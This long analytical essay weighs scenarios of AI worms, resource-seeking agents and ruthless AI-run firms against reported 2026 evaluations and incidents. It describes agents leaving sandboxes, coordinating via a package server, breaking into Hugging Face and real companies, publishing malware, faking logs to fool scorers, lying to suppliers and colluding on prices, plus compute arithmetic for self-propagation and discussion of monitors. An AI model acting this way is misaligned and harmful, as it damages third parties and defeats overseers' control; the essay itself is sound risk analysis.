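According to AISI, the test's main weakness is that a model may behave differently once it notices that its surroundings are simulated. The true rate could therefore be lower, although AISI has also found agents acting against real people and organizations during a routine test. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model in AISI's cyber tests, whichever company made it, sometimes took an out-of-scope or forbidden action to reach its goal. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 12.6% of runs and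 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%.

In its own tests of realistic browsing and office work, however, OpenAI found Astra significantly less likely than Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions, such as getting around controls. Both results can be right, because a model may behave well in office work and badly when its task is to break into something. A military attack is more like AISI's test than like office work, and a government would presumably remove the filters too.

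None of these experiments tested Steinhardt's mechanism, because the models that ignored their limits were originals and not faulty copies. The experiments suggest that a weapon could also spread beyond its target more directly, without a copying error. An estimate of this risk that counted only distillation would therefore be too low.

### Why the unrestricted copies would take over

Suppose an AI system is restricted to a target of 10,000 machines and has copied itself onto all of them. If one copy loses that restriction and its descendants double in number every three days, they will outnumber the restricted copies after 40 days and reach about a million after 60. This can happen without any copy intending it, because only the unrestricted copies still have new machines to spread to.

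Three days is a guess, but it roughly fits Anthropic's October 2026 estimate that an AI worm on household devices would take days to copy itself, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026) reports. The company's researchers compared the worm to a slowly multiplying swarm of fruit flies. They based their rough estimate on one type of device and one earlier network of hijacked machines, and nobody had independently verified it.

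The Slammer worm of January 2003 spread much faster. Researchers who reconstructed the outbreak found that infections initially doubled every 8.5 seconds and that the worm infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Slammer was a tiny program, whereas an AI worm has to transfer a whole model. At Slammer's initial rate, a worm would spread from one machine to a million in less than three minutes. At one doubling every three days, it would take two months, which is long enough for people to notice and react.

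Defenders would first have to notice the worm, and Dubber and Lazar doubt that they would. Skeptics say the traffic from copying such large files would give it away. Dubber and Lazar answer that thieves have taken hundreds of gigabytes from large companies without being detected in time, and that a well-designed weapon would put its full model only on suitable machines and leave small programs elsewhere. That is a fair answer for a weapon that spreads carefully, but Steinhardt's dominant strain copies itself indiscriminately. It would also enter the best-monitored networks, where somebody is most likely to catch it and warn everyone else.

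Spreading also takes skill, which small models still lack. UA.News' *Autonomous AI Could Spread Over the Internet* (2026) reports that Anthropic found models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the separate steps of self-propagation but made mistakes when they combined them. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed the whole cycle in a simplified experiment. Anthropic expected small models to reach a similar level by the end of 2026 if the trend continued.

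### How many machines it could reach

Slammer infected at least 75,000 machines, a tiny part of the internet even in 2003. It relied on a single flaw in one company's database software, so it could infect only machines with that flaw. Most famous worms were limited in a similar way. Nicolas Papernot, who led the Toronto team, explains in The Standard's *Why AI makes computer worms harder to stop* that an AI worm can tailor its attack to each device. Fixing one set of flaws doesn't stop it, and some of the weaknesses it can use, such as reused passwords, aren't software errors.

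His team tested the worm on a network of 33 machines, including servers, Windows computers and household devices. They ran it 15 times for seven days each. On average it took control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4, or 62% of the network, although only 44% of its individual attempts succeeded. It also exploited flaws that became public after its AI model was trained, by reading the published warnings about them.

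The 62% figure comes from a test network that the researchers had given known weaknesses of a kind common in companies, so it can't be applied directly to the world's computers. Trevor Horwitz, a corporate security chief quoted in TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt*, points out that real networks are full of inconsistent settings, old equipment and security tools, which make spreading harder than in a laboratory. Old equipment can also help an attacker, so his point is stronger for security tools than for old or inconsistently configured systems.

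AI systems have advanced quickly against single networks in AISI's tests. One simulated company network, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* stresses that the network had no active defenders and that the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. Tech Jacks Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks*, a secondhand account, reports that the success rate had risen to 6 of 10 by May.

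AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with strong security controls and no deliberate way in. It expected no model released in 2026 to succeed. On 1 December it announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

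Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and an important Windows protection, the software lacked the latest security updates, and no person or AI system was responding to the intrusion. A configuration error also let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first, though Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* notes that they still had no login details.

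The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) therefore warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organization or evade a capable security team. But the NCSC also said that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. A test by the security company Irregular found clearer limits. Irregular gave GPT-6 Astra challenges based on realistic systems, and Astra found several previously unknown flaws in widely used software. However, most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved, and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports no success in the top category.

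The bigger obstacle for Steinhardt's story is that more skilled models are harder to run on ordinary hardware. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73 million tokens, the word fragments that language models process, and cost $168. At that price, a million such attacks would cost $168 million, which a government could afford. But the government would have to run them in data centers, where it could also stop them. A worm that has escaped its owners must run its model on stolen hardware, and the models that researchers have run on cheap household devices are far weaker than Astra.

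This gap will probably narrow. AISI found that recent open-weight models trailed leading closed models in cyber skills by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The NCSC expects open-weight models to reach the level of the Zero Energy result during 2027, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. An attacker could then copy such a model freely, but it would still run badly on a scattered collection of phones and home computers.

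The worm might do enormous harm without infecting most devices. On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, which Microsoft estimated was less than 1% of all Windows machines. Airlines canceled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations, because so many important organizations used the same product. An attacker could target such organizations deliberately, whereas an indiscriminate worm would hit them only by chance.

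### Whether the damage could be permanent

In all the precedents, those affected recovered, mostly within days or weeks. Slammer existed only in a computer's working memory, so restarting the machine removed it. A fix that prevented reinfection had been available for six months, and network operators blocked the worm's traffic within hours.

NotPetya destroyed data, so recovery took more work. Maersk's chairman later said that the company had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days. This took some luck. The journalist Andy Greenberg reported that the attack had wiped nearly every copy of the directory that controls who can use Maersk's network, but a copy in Ghana survived because a power cut had disconnected it before the attack.

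CrowdStrike withdrew its update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the computers by hand. The company's chief executive said more than 97% of its Windows installations were running again six days later. Recovery from a deliberate attack can take longer. After an AI-assisted attack on the UK's Department for Work and Pensions in late November 2026, many online benefit services were still unavailable on the fifth day, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

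Steinhardt expects the worm he describes to be different because it keeps inventing new attacks. If people patched every flaw it had used and then connected a new computer, the worm would find another flaw. Dubber and Lazar similarly describe a weapon that keeps spare copies of itself in many countries and could repair its own network whenever defenders removed part of it. Defenders would have to find every fragment among billions of devices, and could never be certain that they had. Dubber and Lazar think complete removal might require rebuilding large parts of the world's telecommunications.

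Rebuilding telecommunications would be hugely expensive but possible. A worm that is impossible to eradicate wouldn't necessarily make computers permanently unusable, just as people live with many pests that they can't eradicate. To lock humanity out of all digital devices forever, the worm would also have to get into machines that people build and run without connecting them to anything infected. Engineers could start with isolated computers and simple programs, reconnect them slowly, and try again as often as necessary, and the worm would have to defeat every attempt.

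An AI worm also depends on what it destroys, because it needs electricity, working chips and usually a network. If it brings down the power grid, most of its copies stop within hours. If it leaves the grid and the networks running, people can use them to rebuild. Slammer had a mild form of this problem, since its own traffic clogged the connections it needed and slowed its growth. A worm could avoid the problem by keeping machines running while making them useless to their owners, but the owners could still unplug them.

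Every recovery so far has had outside help, which is the main reason for caution. Maersk could buy new computers from unaffected companies, fly in staff and coordinate by phone. During the CrowdStrike outage, more than 99% of Windows machines still worked. If most of the world's devices failed together, the factories that make replacement chips would also be down, along with the banks that process payments for them and the systems that dispatch trucks. People would urgently need food and water long before anyone finished building a new internet. We have no precedent for how long recovery would take. Very many people could die in the meantime, even if the loss of computers turned out to be temporary.

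Dubber and Lazar therefore recommend manual controls for water and power, paper copies of critical records, and networks divided into separate parts. These measures work however intelligent the worm is, since no program can infect a hand-operated valve. A country with these measures could keep people alive while it rebuilt, so permanent loss would be hard to imagine. Many operators haven't adopted them because they cost money and managers trust their existing defenses.

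### Will AI favor attackers or defenders?

Barak thinks that cybersecurity is "probably defense-dominated", meaning that AI will help defenders more than attackers. He argues in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* that software is insecure partly because companies earn money from new features and often don't pay for the damage their security flaws cause. He contrasts this with TeX, a typesetting program by the computer scientist Donald Knuth. Knuth stopped adding features in 1990 and has only fixed errors since, and almost none remain. If AI makes programming almost free, companies will no longer have to choose between features and repairs. Eventually AI could help prove mathematically that important programs do what their designers specified.

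Much of the remaining insecurity comes from tedious work that nobody does. Hospitals and city halls can't afford staff to install every update and watch their networks day and night. Barak expects AI agents to do this cheaply. He adds that defenders could gain the advantage in many other areas too, if intelligence grows with computing power and if society ensures that well-meaning organizations have far more computing power than criminals and use it wisely. He allows that this may not hold in the short run, since attackers may adopt new tools sooner.

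Dubber and Lazar expect the danger to arrive in that short run. In 2025, they thought specialized AI tools could already handle nearly every stage of a cyberattack alone or almost alone, and that the tools' weakest ability was deciding independently what to do inside a network. They imagined a weapon made of several AI modules directed by another. The Zero Energy result suggests that they were, if anything, too cautious, because one general-purpose model planned and carried out a long attack by itself, though with a narrow goal and no opposition. They have less evidence for their claim that running such a model across scattered machines is only an engineering problem, a few years from being solved.

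They also doubt that an international ban would help. Cyberweapons are cheap and easy to deny, and a government can't prove what it has without revealing the flaws its weapons exploit. If they are right, the outcome depends mainly on how fast defenses improve.

The two sides disagree less than it seems, because Barak mostly describes how secure software can become, while Dubber and Lazar worry about machines that nobody maintains. A worm can persist for years on neglected television boxes while banks and governments become more secure. It would be hard to eradicate, but the world's digital infrastructure would still work. To cause permanent loss, the worm must also defeat the best defenders, including people rebuilding from scratch. Barak's argument is therefore strongest against the last two premises and does little against the first four, since a government can still release a weapon that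 escapes its limits even when defenders are winning.

Tests could settle some of this disagreement. AISI's test networks have so far lacked defenders who fight back, but in April it said it planned tests with active monitoring and real-time response. If models keep succeeding against a competent AI defender with similar computing power, Barak's case becomes much weaker. If they usually fail, the Zero Energy result will seem to show only what models can do when nobody fights back.

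Another useful measure is how long neglected devices remain open to attack after a fix is published. The NCSC now tells organizations to repair exposed systems within hours, and the Toronto worm could use a flaw as soon as it had read a public warning. If Barak is right, small hospitals and city halls will close this gap as AI agents take over their maintenance. If only rich organizations close it, Dubber and Lazar's worm will have plenty of devices to infect. Attackers would also benefit if open-weight models matched the best closed ones sooner, because defenders would have less time to find and repair flaws first.

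Researchers could test the loss of limits directly by giving a model a restricted target on an isolated network, distilling it into smaller versions and counting how many still respect the restriction. Governments could test recovery with a drill in which a region's power and water operators have to restart without trusting any networked computer. The first real AI worm will also provide evidence. If it disappears within weeks, Steinhardt's last premise will look even less likely. If it survives on household devices for years but can't get into well-maintained ones, Barak will have been partly right, and so will Dubber and Lazar.

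## An AI agent that breaks into computers to gain resources

Nobody means any harm in Steinhardt's resource-gathering story. A curious user asks an AI system for facts about physics, and some weeks later the power grid is down. The premises in between are:

1. Training gives the system a drive to gather information, and a harmless request activates it.
2. During a run of several weeks, the drive becomes stronger than the system's safety training.
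3. The system breaks into other computers to get processing power for more copies of itself.
4. It foresees that people will shut it down, so it attacks power grids, communication networks and defense systems first.
5. People can't respond in time.

If all five hold, Steinhardt imagines the system persuading people to side with it and perhaps taking over drones, but he thinks people are resilient enough that the outcome of the conflict would be uncertain.

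### Where the drive comes from

In the story, the developer trains the system to look things up when this helps with a task, but only if the user's request calls for it. When the user asks for everything about physics, the system at first stops after five or ten facts, but the user finds a way to keep it going. A language model chooses each new word based on the text so far, and after weeks that text consists almost entirely of the system gathering information. Steinhardt expects the system to continue this pattern even where it conflicts with its safety training.

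One reader of his post asked how a single user could change a system that has hundreds of millions of users, since the effects of all their conversations should average out. The effects don't have to average out, because the change happens in the text of one long run, not in the model's parameters. But this makes premise 3 harder to support, because a fresh copy on a stolen machine would start with the ordinary model's habits and safety training, unless the original also gave it the text of that run or persuaded it to help.

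Another reader thought two parts of the story were in tension. A system that continues a pattern will keep looking up facts, but breaking into a data center to look them up faster is a new kind of action. To start doing that, the system needs either new reasoning about how to reach its goal or a series of small steps that lead from looking up facts to breaking in.

OpenAI described such a series in its technical report of August 2026. On 8 May that year, an agent in training needed some files from the internet, which it couldn't reach. It tried unsuccessfully to get out through an internal server that supplied software packages. On 12 May an agent that was missing a different file left a note on that server, asking other agents to upload it. By 26 May agents had used the server to reach the internet, and on 26 June they gained administrator rights over the server. OpenAI found that training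 had sometimes rewarded such behavior. Over one training run, the model probed systems outside its task more and more often.

That fits Steinhardt's definition of a drive fairly well, since training strengthened a habit that then appeared across many tasks. But the habit was to finish the task by any available means, and gathering information was only one of them. OpenAI also found that models were more likely to probe their surroundings and join other agents in going out of bounds the longer they worked. This broadly supports premise 2, though for a different reason than Steinhardt's. The agents were stuck on very hard or impossible tasks and tried increasingly risky methods, whereas his system gradually gets into trouble by repeating something harmless.

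### How much computing power it would need

For premise 3, Steinhardt did the arithmetic. He assumes that GPT2030++ needs at most 10¹⁴ operations to produce one token, about a hundred times his guess for GPT-4. He puts human thinking at roughly four tokens per second, so one copy at human speed needs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Hardware that performs 10¹⁸ operations per second can therefore run

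10¹⁸ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2,500 copies.

In one week, these 2,500 copies do 2,500 weeks of work, or about 48 years' worth. This figure applies only to work the copies can divide up, such as searching for many separate security flaws. They would make little progress in a week on a job where each step depends on the one before. Steinhardt assumes the copies work at human speed because the same hardware could run far fewer fast ones.

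The system could look for this hardware in people's homes. Criminals already run botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, and some have exceeded 10 million machines. Steinhardt supposes that by 2030, 30% of the machines in such a botnet will have a chip that performs 3 × 10¹³ operations per second. That gives

10⁷ × 0.3 × 3 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10¹⁹ operations per second,

which seems to be 90 times more than enough. But a model this large doesn't fit on one home computer, so many machines would have to exchange data constantly over ordinary internet connections. This is the source of the thousandfold loss that the systems engineers warned him about. With that loss, the system needs 10²¹ operations per second, and his largest botnet is about 11 times too small. One of the engineers also expected each token to take a second or more, so a copy would think at a quarter of human speed at best.

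Chips in a data center sit side by side with fast connections, so most of this loss disappears. Steinhardt had excluded the biggest, best-guarded centers from his scenario, so he looked at smaller companies. In 2023 CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, had at least 3,500 Nvidia H100s, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations per second. An intruder who controlled 30% of them would have had the necessary 10¹⁸ operations per second.

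Newer hardware makes this easier. CoreWeave reported having more than 250,000 Nvidia chips at the end of 2024, and if each matched an H100, 0.4% of them would be enough. Nvidia rates its later B200 chip at about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, so an intruder would need about 450 B200s. Home computers have changed roughly as Steinhardt expected. Microsoft requires laptops sold as Copilot+ PCs to have a special chip that performs 4 × 10¹³ operations per second, although these operations are simpler than the ones he counted.

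The cost of running the model makes a bigger difference. The makers of the strongest closed models don't publish it, but it can be estimated for open-weight models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. At the usual two operations per parameter, that is 7.4 × 10¹⁰ operations, about 1,350 times fewer than Steinhardt assumed for GPT2030++. The number of copies changes accordingly:

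| Operations per token | Copies in a data center (10¹⁸ per second) | Copies on the largest botnet, after the thousandfold loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ (Steinhardt's upper limit) | 2,500 | 225 |
| 1.6 × 10¹³ (his median for 2030) | 15,600 | 1,400 |
| 10¹² (his guess for GPT-4) | 250,000 | 22,500 |
| 7.4 × 10¹⁰ (DeepSeek-V3) | 3.4 million | 300,000 |

These numbers overstate what the intruder could run, because they use the chips' rated speed, and chips usually reach only a fraction of it when generating text. DeepSeek-V3 is also far weaker than GPT2030++. Still, Steinhardt deliberately set his upper limit for the compute needed high. With his median estimate, the botnet is too small by a factor of less than two, rather than 11. The data center route looks easier than it did in 2023, and the botnet route depends on whether a system as capable as GPT2030++ can run on little compute.

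The intruder must also go unnoticed. Companies like CoreWeave rent these chips out by the hour, so they have a good reason to find out why 450 of them are doing work that nobody is paying for.

### What AI agents did in 2026

The best-documented real case began on 7 July 2026, when OpenAI restarted a set of hacking tests called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a program through one particular flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of those were probably impossible. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without internet access, but they found a way to leave each other messages on the server that supplied software packages, and then a way to reach the internet.

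Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened next. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents found login details that users had exposed on the internet, ran their own commands on dozens of Hugging Face servers and copied private data and code.

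The agents were trying to get a passing score. They had quickly worked out how to produce the hidden data without solving the tasks, but they expected an automated scorer to read their records and reject answers obtained by cheating. According to Wijk and colleagues, they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how this scorer worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more weight on the search for ready-made solutions. OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check for cheating, so the agents could have handed in the answers they already had.

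Early on 12 July a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment, and the investigators couldn't find out why. On 13 July Hugging Face locked the remaining agents out of its systems. Other agents kept working on OpenAI's internal systems and had administrator access to a research cluster by 19 July. An alert that day finally led OpenAI to investigate and stop the tests.

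The attack prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, covers 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organizations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that ran the test environment.

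In four of the six runs, Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company whose name matched a real website. It attacked the real company, took login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs, it eventually recognized that the system was real but continued.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. It needed an email address to open an account there, and a phone number to get the email address. It tried several ways of getting money for a phone number before it found an email provider that didn't require one. The package ran on 15 real systems in the hour or so before the registry's security software removed it. An unreleased Anthropic model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, then concluded that the company was real and stopped on its own.

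The agents that acted against real people and organizations in AISI's routine test also had live internet access. METR has collected 44 incidents in which agents from major developers worked against their users' intentions, left their test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

### How closely this resembles the story

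These agents went far beyond their tasks, and some gathered resources for later use. At OpenAI, some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and collected login details and access because these might help the group. Mythos 5's search for money is a smaller example of this. But Steinhardt's premise 3 is about hardware, and no agent in these reports stole hardware to run copies of itself. OpenAI's agents took over a rented computer at Modal, a cloud company, but they used it as a better route to the internet. They had no need to steal processing power, since OpenAI was already supplying it.

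Premise 4 has the least support. When Hugging Face cut them off, some agents decided to wait until the service came back, and one told the others that its login had stopped working. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's analysis told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was fairly cautious. Wijk and colleagues describe no agent that attacked anything to avoid being shut down. Several agents even ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances or end their runs, so that other agents could learn from the results. Other agents sometimes pressed them hard to do this.

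Some agents tried to hide what they had done. At least 20% of those studied showed interest in altering their records, and about 7% successfully faked entries, though only in small trials. In every case that Wijk and colleagues examined, the agent's stated purpose was to fool the automated scorer, not a person. This is somewhat reassuring, but an agent that can fake its records to fool a scorer can also deceive a human reviewer.

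The intrusion also continued after the agents that started it were gone, even though each agent worked only on its own test. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found secret keys that earlier agents had left on the package server and used them to regain administrator access. Steinhardt's story assumes a single system that keeps a goal for weeks, but it seems that intrusions can be quite persistent without such a system.

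All of this evidence has weaknesses. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents read most of the material because there was so much of it, and these agents made errors and often sided with the agents they were reading about. The investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Anthropic concluded that no model pursued a goal of its own, but it had made the models itself and was still arranging an outside review by METR when it published.

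### Bounded misalignment

Barak's idea of bounded misalignment, that models may break rules to finish a task but don't secretly pursue an unrelated goal, describes these incidents well. OpenAI's agents broke into another company to pass a test. Barak published the idea in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* on 13 July, before anyone outside the affected companies knew about the attack.

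But a failure can be bounded in this sense and still do enormous damage. Steinhardt's system breaks into computers to gather more of the information its user asked for, and it attacks the power grid so that it can continue. It has no unrelated goal. Barak accepts that bounded misalignment could be extremely harmful as people use AI in more important settings.

His optimism rests more on what bounded misalignment means for supervision. If one model works on a task while a second watches it, and neither has a secret goal, they have no reason to collude. The monitor may miss something, but adding more monitors makes that less likely, and a monitor can safely be stronger than the model it watches. If all the models shared a hidden goal, extra monitors would be useless.

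The July attack partly supports this. OpenAI had AI monitors that read models' reasoning, but it wasn't using them on these tests. They worked very well when it ran them on the records afterward, and OpenAI estimates that the current version of the monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

On the other hand, the agents started with different tasks and no common goal, and they still worked together once they could exchange messages. Of 533 agents that were already on the message board before the attack, over 90% took part. One agent hesitated because it had no permission to attack another company's systems, then went ahead when another agent posted the word "GO". Some agents refused, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. A monitor that only reads an agent's records isn't looking for help, but it does read messages written to persuade.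 Nobody has shown how often such messages would sway a monitor.

Barak doesn't define bounded misalignment precisely or promise that it will last as models improve. He also admits that testing for hidden goals gets harder when models can tell they are being tested. He expects careful monitoring during training to reveal a change before models become good at hiding it.

### Could people respond in time?

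OpenAI's response in 2026 was slow. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using the message board. On 27 June an alert led staff to the same behavior, and those on call said the test didn't need to stop. After the agents' activity crashed the package server on 4 July, OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed testing three days later, before the leaders in charge of the response understood what the agents had been using the server for. Agents were exchanging messages again within a day.

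OpenAI took 12 days to contain the agents after they escaped on 8 July, longer than the week Steinhardt's system needs to do its 50 years of work. Anthropic took even longer to discover its earliest incident, which dates from April, and it found all three in late July. The two affected organizations it had managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

Much of this delay came from not looking, which companies can fix. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind a severe alert if they can't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes, and it paused some of its training while it improved its defenses. The tests also ran without the protections of its public products. OpenAI repeated them with the software and instructions that ordinary ChatGPT users get, which could reduce the models' tendency to break into other systems more than a hundredfold. Steinhardt's curious user would presumably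 have those protections, so his scenario is more likely to start inside an AI company than with such a user.

OpenAI easily stopped the agents once it understood what was happening, because they were running on its own hardware. A system with copies in several companies' data centers would be much harder to stop, since each company would have to find the copies in its own data centers. Premise 3 matters so much because, without stolen hardware, the developer can stop the system by switching off its own machines.

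Premise 4 makes the response easier. The 2026 break-ins went unnoticed partly because so little stopped working, and OpenAI investigated in early July because of a crash. A power cut would alert everybody. Like the worm, the system would also lose its own electricity, along with the cameras and messaging servers it hacks for information in Steinhardt's scenario. A system whose goal was to learn more about physics would do better to stay hidden and keep gathering information. That would still be a serious loss of control, but far less serious than a catastrophe.

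One of Steinhardt's readers doubted that any single agent could threaten the whole world, because it would need to collect data and test its plans, which would become more noticeable as the agent grew, and it would have trouble controlling its copies. The Hugging Face attack offers some support for the last point, because the agents interfered with each other and ignored requests to pause. The reader thought it more likely that people would willingly give AI agents increasing economic power over several years, in which case the agents wouldn't need to break into anything.

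## Companies run by AI that compete without restraint

In Steinhardt's competition story, owners give their AI systems power willingly because the systems earn them money. As a chain of premises, it looks like this:

1. Many competing companies hand their business decisions to AI systems.
2. More ruthless systems earn more, so owners make theirs as ruthless as they can.
3. Regulators punish only the offenses they can see.
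4. In training, the systems acquire drives to earn money, weaken competitors, get around rules and persuade people that they are good.
5. One company goes too far, and its system sets out to eliminate all competitors.
6. The system designs cheap household robots with a hidden weapon, and people buy hundreds of millions of them without anyone finding it.
7. The robots give the system more force than any army, and it eliminates everyone who resists.

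The first four premises describe ordinary market pressure. A salesman who works on commission and rarely meets an inspector has much the same incentives. Premise 5 moves from commercial rivalry to planned violence, and the robots need advances that several industries have not yet made. Researchers have tested the market pressure in many experiments since 2023.

### How much companies delegate

Companies have used algorithms to set prices for years. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) reports that AI pricing jobs have grown more than tenfold as a share of all pricing jobs since 2010. It lists Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu among the companies that have started using generative AI for pricing. These facts don't show how much authority the systems have, because a company can let AI suggest prices and leave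 the decision to people. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) describes designs from some sellers of such tools in which an agent prepares a price change and an employee approves it. If Steinhardt is right, competition will push companies to stop requiring that approval.

For now, a company that handed over everything to AI would probably lose money. Andon Labs, which tests AI agents in business, gives each model $500 to run a simulated vending machine in San Francisco for one year. The model has to find suppliers, negotiate by email, set prices and deal with complaints. In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run in the original *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), the model treated its orders as delivered before they had arrived. It failed to stock the machine and announced after about 18 days that the business was closing.

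Models have improved a lot since then. On the leaderboard of Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a harder version, GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,515. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* gives Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000. The best score has risen by about $822 a month, and at that rate AI would reach that amount in almost five years, around 2031. That fits Steinhardt's expected dates for GPT2030++ fairly well, though a straight line is a crude forecast.

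AI agents have done worse in other tests. *AutoVend* (2026) had five AI agents run a network of vending machines, where every restock required a paid site visit. Four of them did worse than a simple program that followed fixed inventory rules. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google invent businesses and run them in the real world. The 15 businesses on its list, including a same-day printer of funeral programs, have made 12 sales in total, and all of them have lost money, about $2,700 combined.

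### Whether ruthless systems earn more

One way to test premises 2 and 4 is to train a model only to win customers and see what else changes. El and Zou (2025) did this in *Moloch's Bargain* with two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. Each task used 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing.

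For each item, a model wrote two versions. A simulated audience of 20 people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them, and El and Zou trained the model on the version that most of the audience preferred. In a second training method, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. El and Zou then used a stronger model, GPT-4o, to look for false or harmful content in the messages. These are the percentages it flagged before and after training with the second method:

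| Content flagged | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims in sales pitches | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Encouragement of harmful behavior in posts | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

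Nine of the ten rates went up, although the models were instructed to stay truthful. In one sales pitch, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, though the product description didn't mention silicone. So market pressure can make a model less honest even when nobody wants it to.

The effects are small, though. The most quoted result, a 189% rise in disinformation, is the increase from 1.7% to 4.8% in Qwen's social media posts. Qwen made false claims in about 13 of 1,024 sales pitches, up from about 9, while its sales hardly improved. Llama became more popular on social media while spreading less disinformation. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with a differently designed audience, false sales claims and populism still increased, but disinformation in campaign statements didn't change on average, and encouragement of harmful behavior fell slightly.

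They also showed pairs of product descriptions to real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56%). That was very close to the improvement in the simulation. This result shows that the training made the descriptions more appealing to people, but not that false claims were the reason. Unlike real customers, the simulated ones also couldn't return a watch case that wasn't silicone.

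Andon Labs' vending tests allow for more kinds of misconduct. The company tells each model that only its final bank balance counts, which is probably close to what the owners in Steinhardt's scenario would do. In the competitive version, several models run vending machines at the same location and can email each other. *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) describes a round in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3 competed and soon began coordinating prices.

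According to Inc. Russia, Sol persuaded its rivals not to sell drinks below $2.15 a bottle, then immediately lowered its price to $2.14. Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight, and Opus matched the lower price the next day. Sol then complained to the simulated management and demanded that they fine or disqualify Opus. Opus proposed or joined price cartels in all six games and broke 11 agreements, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi. Opus also offered its rivals wholesale discounts if they kept their retail prices at the level it wanted, and threatened a price war if they refused.

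Dishonesty was sometimes clearly profitable. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes how Claude Opus 5.5 asked a supplier for a discount and didn't get it. The model then told a second supplier that it was already paying the discounted prices, and the second supplier matched them. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or had reasoned about making up a false one, so these cases aren't just memory errors.

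But GPT-6 Astra, the model with the highest average balance, never lied, according to Andon Labs. GPT-6 Sol lied to suppliers and earned about $1,100 less. These models differ in many other ways, so we can't tell from this comparison whether ruthlessness increases profits. A better test would be to run the same model twice, once with strict instructions to be honest and once without.

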